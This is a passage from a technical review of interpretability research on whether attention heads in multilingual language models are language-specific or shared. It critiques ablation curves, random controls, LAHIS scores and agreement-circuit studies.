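Later work suggests that some apparent self-repair is behaviour that also occurs in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what adjacent layers add to the running state in such runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer's output partly cancelled the previous layer's. The similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The effect was strongest in the first two thirds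 of each model, which in Llama would include layers 13 and 14, where the leading translation heads are.

The next layer cancels additions only in some directions. If a layer responds to an addition in some direction with $\lambda$ times that addition, the net change in the running state is $1 + \lambda$ times the original addition. Patrawala and colleagues computed $\lambda$ for the fifty directions in which the previous layer's output was strongest, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. Many values were near −1, meaning the next layer erased the addition almost completely, while others were near 0.5, meaning it strengthened the addition by about half.

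If the next layer would have erased a head's output anyway, removing that head does little damage, even though no other component compensates for the loss. The small ablation effect then fairly measures how little of the head's output survives. Patrawala and colleagues also found signs of repair. When they hid a layer's output from the next layer, the next layer's output tended to point in the same direction as the missing one. They caution that this may be a separate mechanism and that such a large change puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use. They studied whole layers rather than heads, and the feed-forward parts seem to do most of the cancelling.

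It is not clear how much self-repair to expect after ablating heads in Llama's middle layers. All known compensating components are in late layers, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* attributes this to the usual method of measurement, which becomes less reliable further from the output. The heads that compensate for a middle-layer head may just be harder to detect.

Self-repair distorts the ranking of heads less than it distorts estimates of their effect sizes. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error leaves them near the top. If self-repair hid 70% of the effect of Llama's strongest translation head and none of the median head's, the ratio between their measured effects would fall from 116 to about 35. Heads near a cut-off, such as tenth place, are much more likely to be misranked.

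### A published curve with a random control

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) plotted curves for heads that retrieve information from a long text. In their test, the question and the relevant sentence need not share any words, and a head may have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and help produce the name "Yuki". They ranked heads by how much each head's output from the relevant sentence raised the score of the correct answer, minus the same quantity for an equally long stretch of other text. They compared this ranking with two based on literal copying, which credit a head for attending to the same word that the model is producing.

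The results for Qwen3-8B come from 800 examples not used in the scoring. The metric is ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an answer matches the correct one.

| Heads ablated | Ranked by contribution to the answer | Ranked by copying, literal questions | Ranked by copying, non-literal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| 5 | 0.321 | 0.406 | 0.428 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.292 | 0.337 |

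When the researchers ablated random heads, the score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402 across the whole curve. Ablating the top fifty heads by contribution moved the score so far outside this range that the conclusion hardly depends on how many random sets the researchers drew. The result at five heads is less secure, because ablating the top five lowered the score by 0.080, while the largest drop with random heads anywhere on the curve was 0.043.

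One of the copying rankings raised the score to 0.428 at five heads. Gema and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking selects causally irrelevant heads. But the rise of 0.027 is smaller than the spread among the random results, so it could be noise. At fifty heads, the same ranking lowered the score to 0.337, below any random result. The ranking seems to place some heads that matter too far down the list.

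Single points would also have been misleading in Gemma-3-27B, where Gema and colleagues compared their ranking with one based only on how much each head attended to the relevant sentence. Ablating the heads ranked highest by attention lowered the score more at twenty heads (0.118 against 0.369) and at fifty, but not at smaller numbers, so the better method depends on how many heads are ablated.

A steep curve shows that a set of heads matters as a group, but not that every head in it does. In Qwen3-8B, only two of the top ten heads by contribution were also in the top ten by activation patching. Gema and colleagues therefore describe their set as "collectively causal". The strength of the ablation also matters. They replaced a head's query vector, rather than its output, with an average, so the ablated heads still carried some information from the text. Ablating the outputs could give a curve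 with a different slope.

They also used the curves to test specificity. For each $k$, they subtracted the relative loss on tasks that need no retrieval, such as arithmetic and well-known facts, from the relative loss on retrieval:

$$DS(k) = \frac{R_0 - R(k)}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P(k)}{P_0}$$

Here $R$ is the retrieval score, $P$ is the average accuracy on the other tasks, and the subscript 0 marks the intact model. A value of 1 means the ablation destroys retrieval and leaves the other tasks unharmed. Their ranking had the highest peak in all six models. But the same ablations harmed literal retrieval in five of the six, so the heads were specific compared with arithmetic but much less specific compared with this closely related task.

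The same calculation would work if German replaced retrieval and French replaced arithmetic, provided one also subtracted the result for random heads. Reporting only the highest point of such a curve would exaggerate the difference, because the highest of several noisy values tends to be too high. A researcher could allow for this by putting the heads in several hundred random orders, plotting the full curve for each, and comparing the real curve's highest point with those of the random curves.

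### The curve for German, English and French

Brinton and colleagues plot a dose-response curve for Llama in German, English and French. They describe the effect as "monotonic", meaning that it keeps moving in one direction as more heads are ablated. They do not give the numbers of heads or mention a random curve. The measure is most likely the grammaticality margin, which they discuss just before describing the curve, but they refer only to "performance".

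They add that the number of heads is "unimportant to the overall effect". This can be true of the direction of the effect, but not of its size if the damage keeps growing as they remove more heads.

A monotonic curve is weak evidence by itself, because removing more random heads also tends to do more harm. Of the 32 random controls in the grammar tests, 23 lowered the margin. Suppose each of a curve's four steps adds another random set of heads with the same 23-in-32 chance of lowering the margin. If the steps were independent, the curve would fall at every step about 27% of the time.

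The gap in harm between the chosen and random heads is more informative. Ablating the ten heads in POS-10 did clearly more harm than ablating its control in German, but not in English or French. If the gap widened with more heads in German but stayed near zero in English and French, that would suggest a real difference between the languages. Showing that the heads are specific to German would still require ablating the German set at every $k$ and plotting the harm to all three languages.

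Self-repair complicates even this test. Suppose one head serves both English and Hindi, and a second head can replace it only in English, perhaps because the model saw far more English in training. Ablating the shared head alone causes a harm of 4 in Hindi and none in English, so the head looks specific to Hindi. Once the English backup is also ablated, the harm is 4 in both languages. If the first head truly served only Hindi, the English curve would stay level with its random control however many heads were ablated.

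Curves that start apart may later meet because the languages share a head that has a backup in one of them, or because the model has lost so many heads that it fails at everything. The curve for random sets of heads helps to distinguish these explanations. If ablating random sets of the same size still does little harm where the curves meet, general collapse is unlikely and a backup is the better explanation.

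## Have heads been found that serve only one language?

Several studies report heads that favour one language, but none has convincingly shown a head that serves only one. The strongest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who switched off small sets of heads, each chosen for a particular language, and found that each set tended to matter most for that language. Two earlier studies of older kinds of model found that most heads were shared across languages, with a few exceptions.

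### Early searches

In *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) studied a dedicated translation model that turns French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. It has 96 heads that process the source sentence and 48 cross-attention heads that carry information from the source to the output. To rank the heads separately for each source language, the researchers masked each remaining head in turn, permanently removed the one whose loss lowered BLEU least, and repeated this until no heads were left. For the 48 cross-attention heads alone, this means translating the whole set of sentences 1,176 times per language.

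The most important heads were largely the same for all five languages, and the model could lose about 30% of its heads with little damage. Pruning by a ranking made for one language did not work significantly better than pruning by a common ranking. One of the few exceptions was a cross-attention head that ranked last for Korean but fairly high for the four European languages. Masking it alone lowered BLEU by up to 0.5 in the European languages and raised it by 0.03 in Korean.

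Differences in rank are weak evidence on their own, because when two heads can back each other up, this kind of pruning removes one early and then ranks the other highly. A tiny difference in BLEU could lead to one head surviving for Spanish and the other for Korean, and both would look language-specific. The study also could not have found heads for writing languages other than English, because the model writes only English.

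Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, used a score that copes better with backups. They took XLM-R Base, a multilingual model with 144 heads, trained it in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in 15 languages. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average gain in accuracy from adding a head to the model, taken over many orders $P$ in which the heads could be added:

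$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{P}\big[V(A \cup \{h\}) - V(A)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the set of heads already present, and $V$ is the accuracy above that of a model with no heads. The earlier invented example had two heads that back each other up and together add 8. Whichever comes first adds 8 and the other adds nothing, so each has an average value of 4 instead of the zero it got from single ablations.

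The values correlated strongly between all the languages except Swahili. The fifth head in layer 6 had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. In one example, it linked the endings of two Swahili verb forms that both mean "I live". Held and Yang suggest that it captures an infrequent Swahili pattern and adds noise in other languages.

This head may be the closest anyone has come to finding one that serves a single language, but it does very little for Swahili. When Held and Yang removed the four heads with negative values in English, including this one, Swahili accuracy went from 63.4% to 63.3%, or about five test examples in 5,000. In 56% of the Swahili examples, every word attended mainly to the marks that separate the sentences, compared with 41% in the other languages. Following earlier work, Held and Yang interpret such attention as a sign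 that a head's pattern does not apply. If they are right, the head is inactive more often in Swahili than in the other languages, and it may just do less harm there. Swahili also had the least training data of the 15 languages, and Held and Yang leave open whether its grammar or this shortage makes it different.

Their pruning results are more reliable. They chose the heads on 512 development examples and tested on separate data. Removing the heads with negative values for a language raised accuracy by 1.59 points on average, while removing random heads (an average of ten draws) lowered it in nearly every language. The largest gain came when they trained the model to label parts of speech instead. Accuracy in Chinese rose by 12.4 points after they removed 18 heads, though removing 18 random heads also raised it by 5.1. Some heads trained mostly on other languages evidently interfere with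 Chinese, but this doesn't show that Chinese needs any particular head.

### Scoring heads on ordinary text

Liu and colleagues worked with three general-purpose models, Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Their method, LAHIS (short for Language Attention Head Importance Scores), attaches a gate $m_h$ to each head and multiplies the head's output by it. A gate of 1 leaves the head as it is, and a gate of 0 switches it off. The model then reads Wikipedia text in one language, and a backward pass gives the rate at which the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is the logarithm of perplexity, would change with each gate. The score of head $h$ in language $c$ is

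$$\text{LAHIS}_c(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_c}\left[\left|m_h \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_h}\right| \cdot \mathbb{1}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_h} < 0\right)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{X}_c$ is the text in that language and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A negative gradient means that turning the head up would lower the loss, so the head is helping. With the gate at 1, the size of the gradient is a straight-line estimate of how much the loss would rise if the head were off. This is attribution patching with zero in place of the head's output on another prompt, and it has the same trouble with curves that flatten out.

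Counting only the helpful cases can rank a head with no average effect above one that helps on every text. Suppose one head lowers the loss by 0.10 on half the texts and raises it by 0.10 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, but its score is 0.05. A head that lowers the loss by 0.04 on every text scores only 0.04.

The zero baseline matters more because it removes even the constant part of a head's output. LAHIS can therefore detect a head that only signals "this is German", which Brinton and colleagues' translation scores would miss.

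Most heads scored low in every language, and those that scored high were mainly in the lower layers. Liu and colleagues first looked for heads that all the languages share. In Aya, they took the top 4% of heads for each language and kept only the heads that made this cut-off in every language, which left about 1% of the model's heads. In Llama, they started from the top 19% and ended with about 5%. They do not explain why the cut-offs differ so much. Switching off these language-general heads lowered an automatic score for news summaries from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama, whereas switching off random heads changed it by less than a point. Some summaries became repetitive or meaningless.

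Their rule for each language's own heads takes the top 2% for that language (about 20 in Aya) and removes the language-general ones, which are on every language's list. This is looser than the word "specific" suggests, because a head that scores highly in nine of the ten languages can still count as specific to each of the nine.

### What happens to perplexity

Liu and colleagues switched off each language's own heads and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text in that language. The table gives the results for English and one other language in each model.

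| Model and language | All heads on | Random heads off | The language's own heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Aya, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Llama, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Llama, English | 8.36 | 8.65 | 10.01 |
| Mistral, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |
| Mistral, English | 5.08 | 5.17 | 5.73 |

In all 27 comparisons across the three models, ablating random heads never raised perplexity by more than 5%, while ablating a language's own heads raised it by between 13% and 117%. Liu and colleagues do not say how many random draws they made, and they may have made as few as one per model. The gap is so wide that more draws would probably not change the outcome.

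The chosen heads are mostly in the lower layers, and nothing indicates that the random heads came from the same layers, so part of the gap could be due to depth.

Liu and colleagues also do not mention using separate texts to choose the heads and to test them, and both steps used Wikipedia. Chance should have little effect with several hundred thousand tokens per language, but heads chosen on encyclopedia articles may partly reflect the style and subjects of those articles. Testing the same heads on novels or conversations would show how much of the effect is due to the language.

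### The language-by-language matrix

To test whether the heads are specific to one language, Liu and colleagues also switched off each language's heads and measured perplexity in all the other languages. Perplexity in almost every language rose most when they removed that language's own heads.

The matrix also fixes the weakness of the random control. There are as many Hindi heads as Chinese heads, and both sets come from the same scoring method and presumably sit in similar layers. If removing the Hindi heads harms Chinese much less than removing the Chinese heads does, depth can't explain the difference.

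But a dark diagonal is easier to get than it looks. These figures are invented:

| Heads switched off | Rise in German | Rise in French |
|---|---|---|
| German heads | 5 | 4 |
| French heads | 4 | 5 |

Ablating the heads chosen for German or French harms that language most, but it does four fifths as much harm to the other, so these heads do not serve only one language. Choosing the heads that matter most for German and then testing them on German will produce a dark diagonal in a heatmap of ablation effects whenever the rankings differ between languages and the score used to rank the heads is reasonably accurate. If the same texts are used to choose and test the heads, even chance differences will produce one. The size of the contrast therefore matters more than its presence, and it should be reported with a measure of its uncertainty.

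Reading along a row brings in a further problem, because perplexity has no common scale across languages. Aya starts at 2.89 in Hindi and 8.66 in Chinese, so a rise of one point is 35% in Hindi and 12% in Chinese. Ratios would be fairer than differences. Some languages are also more fragile than others, as the much larger loss in Swahili than in English after random masking showed in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*. Reading down a column avoids both problems, since it compares different heads within one language, and Liu and colleagues' own statement about the diagonal is a comparison of this kind. One can combine rows and columns:

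$$\big[H_A(S_A) - H_B(S_A)\big] - \big[H_A(S_B) - H_B(S_B)\big]$$

where $H$ is the rise in log perplexity and $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the heads chosen for languages $A$ and $B$. This is the earlier difference of differences, with the other language's heads in place of random ones.

### Grammar, vocabulary or language identity?

We can't tell from perplexity what the model lost. When Aya's Chinese perplexity rises from 8.66 to 14.1, the typical probability of the correct next token falls to 61% of its former value. Suppose that, without the Chinese heads, the model moved 39% of its probability at every step to tokens of other languages and kept the Chinese tokens in the same proportions to one another. Perplexity would rise by the same amount, even though the model's Chinese grammar and vocabulary were intact. A shift this large is unlikely in the middle of a long Chinese article, but a smaller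 one could explain a good part of the rise. So could a loss of common Chinese phrases or of the ability to join characters into words.

Grammaticality margins would distinguish some of these possibilities. If the German heads from LAHIS handled German agreement, removing them should lower the German margin more than removing the French or Hindi heads does. Liu and colleagues tested only which language the model attends to or writes in and how well it answers questions, so their results don't support definite conclusions about grammar.

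The first of these used contradictory facts. A prompt states Alice's profession in two languages, for example "scientist" in Chinese and "teacher" in Hindi, and then asks about it in English. The models tended to answer with the second statement, which is closer to the question. Strengthening the heads of the first language or switching off those of the second raised the share of answers that matched the first statement by about 10 percentage points and lowered the share that matched the second by about 12. Liu and colleagues tried several gate values and report the one with the strongest effect, so the true shift is probably somewhat smaller. They do not report the effect of strengthening or switching off random heads in this test.

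A more striking result is the one mentioned earlier, in which Mistral stopped summarising foreign news in English. Liu and colleagues switched off the top English heads, 5% for Spanish and Vietnamese articles and 1% for the rest, and counted how many of 100 summaries per language were in the right language:

| | Spanish | Vietnamese | Hindi | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 67% | 35% | 74% | 99% | 78% |
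| English heads off | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The quality score for the Vietnamese summaries rose from 50.2 to 80.3, largely because the score compares each summary with a Vietnamese reference and most of the earlier summaries were in English. The model could evidently already write good Vietnamese summaries, and the heads affected which language it used.

Again there is no comparison with random heads. The change from 35 to 100 summaries is far too large to be sampling error, but disturbing any heads on this scale might weaken the tendency towards English, since that tendency may depend on many heads at once. Repeating the test with random sets of 5% and 1% of heads would settle this with little extra work.

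In the last test, Liu and colleagues trained the gates instead of setting them by hand. They trained only the gates on the top 2% of heads, 14 to 20 numbers per model, on 200 questions from XQuAD, a multilingual set of questions about short passages. On 800 other questions, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 61.1% in Aya, from 33.0% to 36.8% in Llama and from 22.5% to 29.0% in Mistral. Training the same number of gates on randomly chosen heads gave 56.2%, 33.7% and 25.2%. On average, training the top heads' gates gave accuracy about 5 points higher than the original models and 4 points higher than training the random heads' gates.

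Here the training and test questions are separate and there is a control, so the gain looks real. But it is poor evidence for specialised heads, because Liu and colleagues left the language-general heads in the set for this test. They also did not train gates on the Chinese heads and test them in Greek, which would help show whether the heads are shared or language-specific.

### One head at a time in English and Hindi

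Naufil's test in English and Hindi used a 4-bit version of Aya-23-8B, which is compressed so that each weight is stored as one of only 16 possible values. He masked heads only in the last 12 layers because, he says, he wanted to finish the project early. He used the same 500 questions about short passages in both languages, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the answers. Matching the questions was a good choice because the two tests then differ only in language and translation quality.

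He lists 31 heads as specific to English and gives the start of a longer list for Hindi. Only 12 of the 384 heads affected neither language. He gives no threshold for what counts as an effect, but this low number suggests that he counted very small changes.

Noise alone would then produce all of his categories of head. Suppose no head had any particular role, and masking any one of them changed ten of the 500 answers at random, each equally likely to become right or wrong. About a quarter of the time, five answers would improve and five would get worse, leaving the score the same. Of 384 heads, about 71 would change only the English score, 71 only the Hindi score, 218 both and 23 neither.

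His own examples suggest this kind of noise. One question asks which substances are more dangerous, and the correct answer is "insoluble uranium compounds". Masking any of eight different heads in seven different layers changed the answer to "soluble uranium compounds". In another example, masking any of five heads corrected a wrong answer about a treaty. The model was probably nearly undecided between two answers, so almost any disturbance could change which one it gave. That is more plausible than eight separate heads being responsible for the word "insoluble".

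The study could easily have measured this noise. Masking the same heads on a second set of 500 questions would show whether the "English" heads still appear specific to English, and grading the same answers twice would show how consistently GPT-3.5 grades. Without either check, the study does not help settle whether language-specific heads exist.

### Heads that set the output language

Liu and colleagues could change the language of a summary by removing heads they had labelled English. This may suggest that a model has separate sets of heads for English, Vietnamese and other languages. The same heads could also carry different information for each language.

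Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found good evidence for this second arrangement. They gave models five example translations and a new sentence, without naming the languages, and corrupted the examples in two ways. To find heads for the output language, they kept the meaning of each example but gave its translation in various other languages. To find heads for meaning, they kept the right language but replaced each translation with an unrelated sentence. Then they ran the corrupted prompt, set one head to its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much of its lost probability the correct next token regained. They did this at the point in the translation where the intact and corrupted prompts led to the most different predictions.

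In Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, only five to ten heads stood out for each task. They were largely the same in all 20 translation directions between English and ten other languages, including Arabic, Japanese, Swahili and Wolof. The heads for the output language ("language heads") were mostly different from the heads for meaning ("translation heads"). Of the heads in the top 5% of either ranking, 13% were in the top 5% of both. These shared heads made up nearly a quarter of each top group, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

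To see what the heads do, Lasnier and colleagues set them to zero while the model followed an explicit instruction to translate. When they zeroed 1% of all heads, chosen from the language heads, Gemma could not stay in the target language when translating out of English and mixed several languages in one sentence. Translations into English stayed in English but were of lower quality. Zeroing translation heads led to more bad translations and more repetition of the source. Zeroing random heads, drawn afresh for each generation, did not have these effects. Zero is a suitable replacement here because a language head's output is probably constant throughout a translation.

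The same head produces different outputs for different target languages. The top language head's average output was similar across translation directions with the same target language and mostly unrelated otherwise, with a few exceptions such as Spanish and Portuguese. When the researchers converted such outputs in a smaller Gemma model into the words they made most likely, translation into French gave "French", "Québec" and "pour", and translation into Swahili gave "Tanzania" and "Kenya". Adding the average outputs of 1% of each type of head made Gemma translate without any instruction, about as well as with one. Taking the meaning heads' outputs from a different pair of languages caused little loss.

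By the definition used so far, these heads are language-general, since removing them harms nearly every language tested, with English the exception. Lasnier and colleagues think that the model defaults to English after training mostly on English text, and that it needs the language heads to override this default for other languages. The LAHIS results fit this explanation well, since in all three models, removing a language's own heads raised perplexity by the smallest percentage for English. Mistral's return to Vietnamese also fits if its English heads strengthen the default.

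Researchers who ablated these heads and tested only English and French would see performance drop sharply in French and hardly at all in English, and could easily mistake them for French heads.

### How specific and shared heads can coexist

Brinton and colleagues found the same leading translation heads in all 56 directions, which seems to contradict LAHIS. Three of the studies used versions of Aya-23-8B, so we can compare which parts of the model they examined.

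| Study | What earns a head a high score | Where the heads are in Aya's 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Lowers the loss on text in one language | Mostly the lower layers |
| Brinton and colleagues | Carries the content of the source sentence | Layers 15 to 20 |
| Naufil | Changes answers when masked | Only the last 12 layers tested |

The lists probably have few heads in common. A model could use different heads to read Chinese and Hindi text in its lower layers, then use the same heads in the middle layers to carry the meaning forward. Brinton and colleagues similarly propose that the model maps the source text into a common space and produces the target text from it. In their behavioural results, one number for each source language and one for each target language together account for 93% of the variation in Llama's BLEU scores and 88% in Aya's. This is evidence against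 much machinery for particular pairs such as Turkish to Hebrew, but a set of heads for reading Turkish and another for writing Hebrew would produce the same pattern.

The studies' findings also differ because of how they select heads. Liu and colleagues remove shared heads before looking for language-specific ones, while Brinton and colleagues average over all directions to find the leading heads. Applied to the same model, the first rule would emphasise differences between languages and the second what they have in common. Even LAHIS found shared heads, and removing them did severe damage in both models tested.

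A comparison by Lasnier and colleagues shows how much the rule matters. They ran their own method on Llama-2-7B for English to Chinese and looked for heads that others had reported in the same model. Four of the top five heads from a study of single-word translation were language heads, but that study's top-ranked head had almost no effect by their measure. For a small Qwen model, they looked for the heads described in *Token Alignment Heads* (2026), which match each word of a translation to its source word, and found none of them among their own. Both methods start from translation and report heads that matter for it. If two searches for translation heads can find entirely different heads, the lack of overlap between Liu and colleagues' heads and Brinton and colleagues' heads is no evidence that either group is wrong.

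## Do languages use the same heads for the same grammatical rule?

Translation and ordinary text draw on many abilities at once. A narrower test keeps the grammatical rule fixed and changes only the language. Most researchers have used subject-verb agreement for this test. Many languages have the rule but mark it to very different degrees, and the model's answer is a choice between two verb forms.

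### Agreement neurons in five languages

Causal work on agreement in transformers began with neurons, which in these studies are single numbers in the running state after a given layer. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, gave English models prompts such as "The mother behind the cars" and changed the number of the subject. They then copied one neuron's value from the changed prompt into a run on the original. If $y$ is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, the neuron's effect is the average relative change in $y$:

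$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{\text{patched}}}{y} - 1\right]$$

If patching raises $y$ from 0.01 to 0.03, the effect is 2.

In GPT-2, the effects of the most influential neurons grew towards the last layers when the verb came directly after its subject. When anything separated the two, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the start and again in the upper middle layers, then fell to zero. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one for adjacent words and one for separated words. They also patched GPT-2's attention heads, but the results were too inconsistent to interpret.

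Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the experiment in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They used two multilingual models, XGLM, which predicts the next word, and multilingual BERT, which fills in blanks. Within each model, the effects rose and fell at similar layers in every language. Effects at the same layer can come from different neurons, so they also compared the top 30 neurons for each language and sentence structure. In XGLM, languages shared significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance, while in multilingual BERT the overlap was rarely significant. But even in XGLM, two languages shared far fewer neurons than two sentence structures within one language did. Mueller and colleagues conclude that most agreement neurons are language-specific.

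That conclusion depends on only the 30 top-ranked neurons, about 0.1% of XGLM's 25,600. When Mueller and colleagues patched more and more neurons together on the simplest sentences, the effect peaked at 16.5% to 37.5% of all neurons, depending on the language. With thousands of neurons involved, the model could use mostly the same ones for two languages, but the two top-30 lists could still have few in common if the rankings differed slightly.

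### One head that carries number in English and Spanish

Results for heads were clearer in a newer model, Google's Gemma 2B. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched its heads on English and Spanish sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb. In English, for example, the correct verb was "has" for the subject "executive" and "have" for "executives". At the position just before the verb, head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect in both languages. In both, head 4 in layer 17 also pushed the model toward the correct form, and head 7 in layer 17 pushed it away.

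Ferrando and Costa-jussà used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the leading head's outputs vary most. In both languages, that direction separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural subjects. A neuron in the feed-forward part of the same layer responds to this signal. Its activation is positive after a plural subject, which raises the scores of forms like "are" and "were", and negative after a singular subject, which raises the scores of forms like "is" and "has". The same neuron also promotes the correct forms of the Spanish verbs in the test.

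They then took the direction from the English sentences, $u_{\text{English}}$, and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences, or subtracted it:

$$a \;\to\; a \pm \alpha\, u_{\text{English}}$$

Adding the English number signal made the model prefer plural verbs after singular Spanish subjects, and subtracting it made the model prefer singular verbs after plural ones. The other leading predictions stayed mostly the same. This is better evidence of sharing between the languages than a match between two lists of heads, because the later layers respond to the English signal in a Spanish sentence as if it were a Spanish one.

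Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a leading head of the same kind. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects.

The experiment does not show how much the model depends on this head. Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose the strength $\alpha$ because it worked well on separate examples, so the added signal may be stronger than anything the head normally produces. Ablating the head and measuring the margin would test this dependence more directly. The two circuits also differed near the end of the model, where the feed-forward part of layer 17 contributed notably more in Spanish, partly through neurons that seem to serve languages other than English. A shared head may therefore supply the grammatical number while other components determine the Spanish word.

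Llama-3.1-8B could have a similar head that is not among the ten that matter most for translation. The small effects that Brinton and colleagues found when they ablated translation heads therefore don't rule out such a head.

### The same test in 29 languages

English and Spanish are related languages that both mark number on the verb. Gidi and colleagues tested a far more varied set of 29 languages, using six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Their prompt, translated into each language, is "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", and the model has to supply the verb form. They swapped pronouns within four pairs: "I" and singular "you", "I" and "he", "we" and "they", and "he" and "they". They patched each pair in both directions, giving eight conditions with 50 prompts each.

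Gidi and colleagues first kept only verbs whose two forms differ in the last token alone. The Spanish forms "meto" and "metes" qualify because one tokenizer splits them into "met" plus "o" or "es", but "conozco" and "conoces" do not because they already differ in the second token. The researchers then removed every prompt on which the model gave the wrong form. Of the 34 initial languages, these filters left 24 that inflect verbs for person or number, which Gidi and colleagues call conjugating languages. The filters also left four that do not (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish) and English, which does so only in the third person singular.

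Gidi and colleagues scored each head in two ways. Write $s_i(t_i)$ for the model's score, before softmax, for the correct final token on prompt $i$. The first measure, target-logit recovery, is the rise in this score when the head's output from the clean prompt replaces its output on the corrupted one:

$$M_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s_i^{\text{patched}}(t_i) - s_i^{\text{corrupted}}(t_i)\big]$$

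The second, minimal-pair recovery, uses the difference $\Delta$ between the scores of the two competing endings, averaged over the prompts:

$$M_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and −2 after patching one head. Minimal-pair recovery is then $2/8 = 0.25$, so the head restores a quarter of the contrast. A head that raised both endings by 1 would have a target-logit recovery of 1 and a minimal-pair recovery of 0.

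Minimal-pair recovery therefore isolates the choice of ending, but it needs two endings to compare. Swedish uses "talar" for every person of the verb "to speak", so only target-logit recovery works there.

For every model and condition, each language has a map with one number per head. Gidi and colleagues took the absolute values and computed the Pearson correlation between the maps of two languages. With minimal-pair recovery, the average correlation among conjugating languages was 0.59. The average was positive in all eight conditions, ranging from 0.50 ("they" to "we") to 0.69 ("I" to "you"). But the standard deviation was 0.32, so some pairs of languages had only weakly related maps. With target-logit recovery, the correlations were lower and more variable.

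The most direct evidence on shared grammar comes from target-logit recovery. In every model family, two conjugating languages had more similar maps than a conjugating and a non-conjugating language. Gidi and colleagues take this to mean that models reuse heads when two languages require the same grammatical operation.

### What can produce a high correlation?

Taking absolute values discards the direction of each head's effect. Suppose a model has five heads, with effects of 0.4, −0.3, 0, 0 and 0 in Spanish and 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0 in Hindi. The second head makes the correct ending less likely in Spanish and more likely in Hindi. The absolute maps are still identical and correlate at 1, while the signed maps correlate at only 0.29. Gidi and colleagues chose absolute values to compare where the important heads are, which is a reasonable aim, but a match in location doesn't show whether a head's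 effect has the same direction in both languages.

A Pearson correlation also gives most of its weight to the largest values. Suppose one head in a 1,024-head model has an effect of 1 in both languages, while the others have small effects with a standard deviation of 0.01, unrelated between the languages. The two maps would still correlate at about 0.91. The average of 0.59 could therefore reflect a few strong shared heads, as in Gemma 2B, with little similarity between the languages in the remaining heads. Gidi and colleagues also tried Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and so gives small effects more weight, but it was noisier and separated strong from weak overlap less well.

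Some heads matter for almost any task, and they would raise the correlation even if the model had no shared mechanism for agreement. A comparison with an unrelated task would show by how much. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) counted how often each head in the small multilingual model BLOOM-560M made a large contribution to the running state. These counts had a correlation of 0.72 between English and Chinese versions of the name-completion task, and 0.48 between name completion and a past-tense task, both in English. The method differs from patching, so one can't subtract 0.48 from Gidi and colleagues' 0.59, but the baseline for such correlations is evidently well above zero.

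Noise could also create a gap between conjugating and non-conjugating languages. Changing the pronoun changes the correct answer in Spanish but not in Swedish, so the effects of patching are probably smaller in Swedish and its map less reliable. An unreliable map correlates poorly with every other map. If $\rho$ is a map's reliability, meaning the correlation between two maps of the same language made from separate prompts, then

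$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

Suppose the true correlation between any two languages is 0.8, and reliability is 0.9 for conjugating languages and 0.4 for the others. The measured correlation would be 0.72 for two conjugating languages, 0.48 for a mixed pair and 0.32 for two non-conjugating languages, even though the true correlation is the same for every pair.

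Noise alone should make pairs of non-conjugating languages the least similar, but in Gidi and colleagues' results, mixed pairs were the least similar overall. This favours a real difference between the groups, but it is not decisive, because three of the four non-conjugating languages are close Scandinavian relatives and may resemble one another for other reasons. Patching a second set of 50 prompts per language would give the reliabilities and largely settle the question.

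### English in the third person singular

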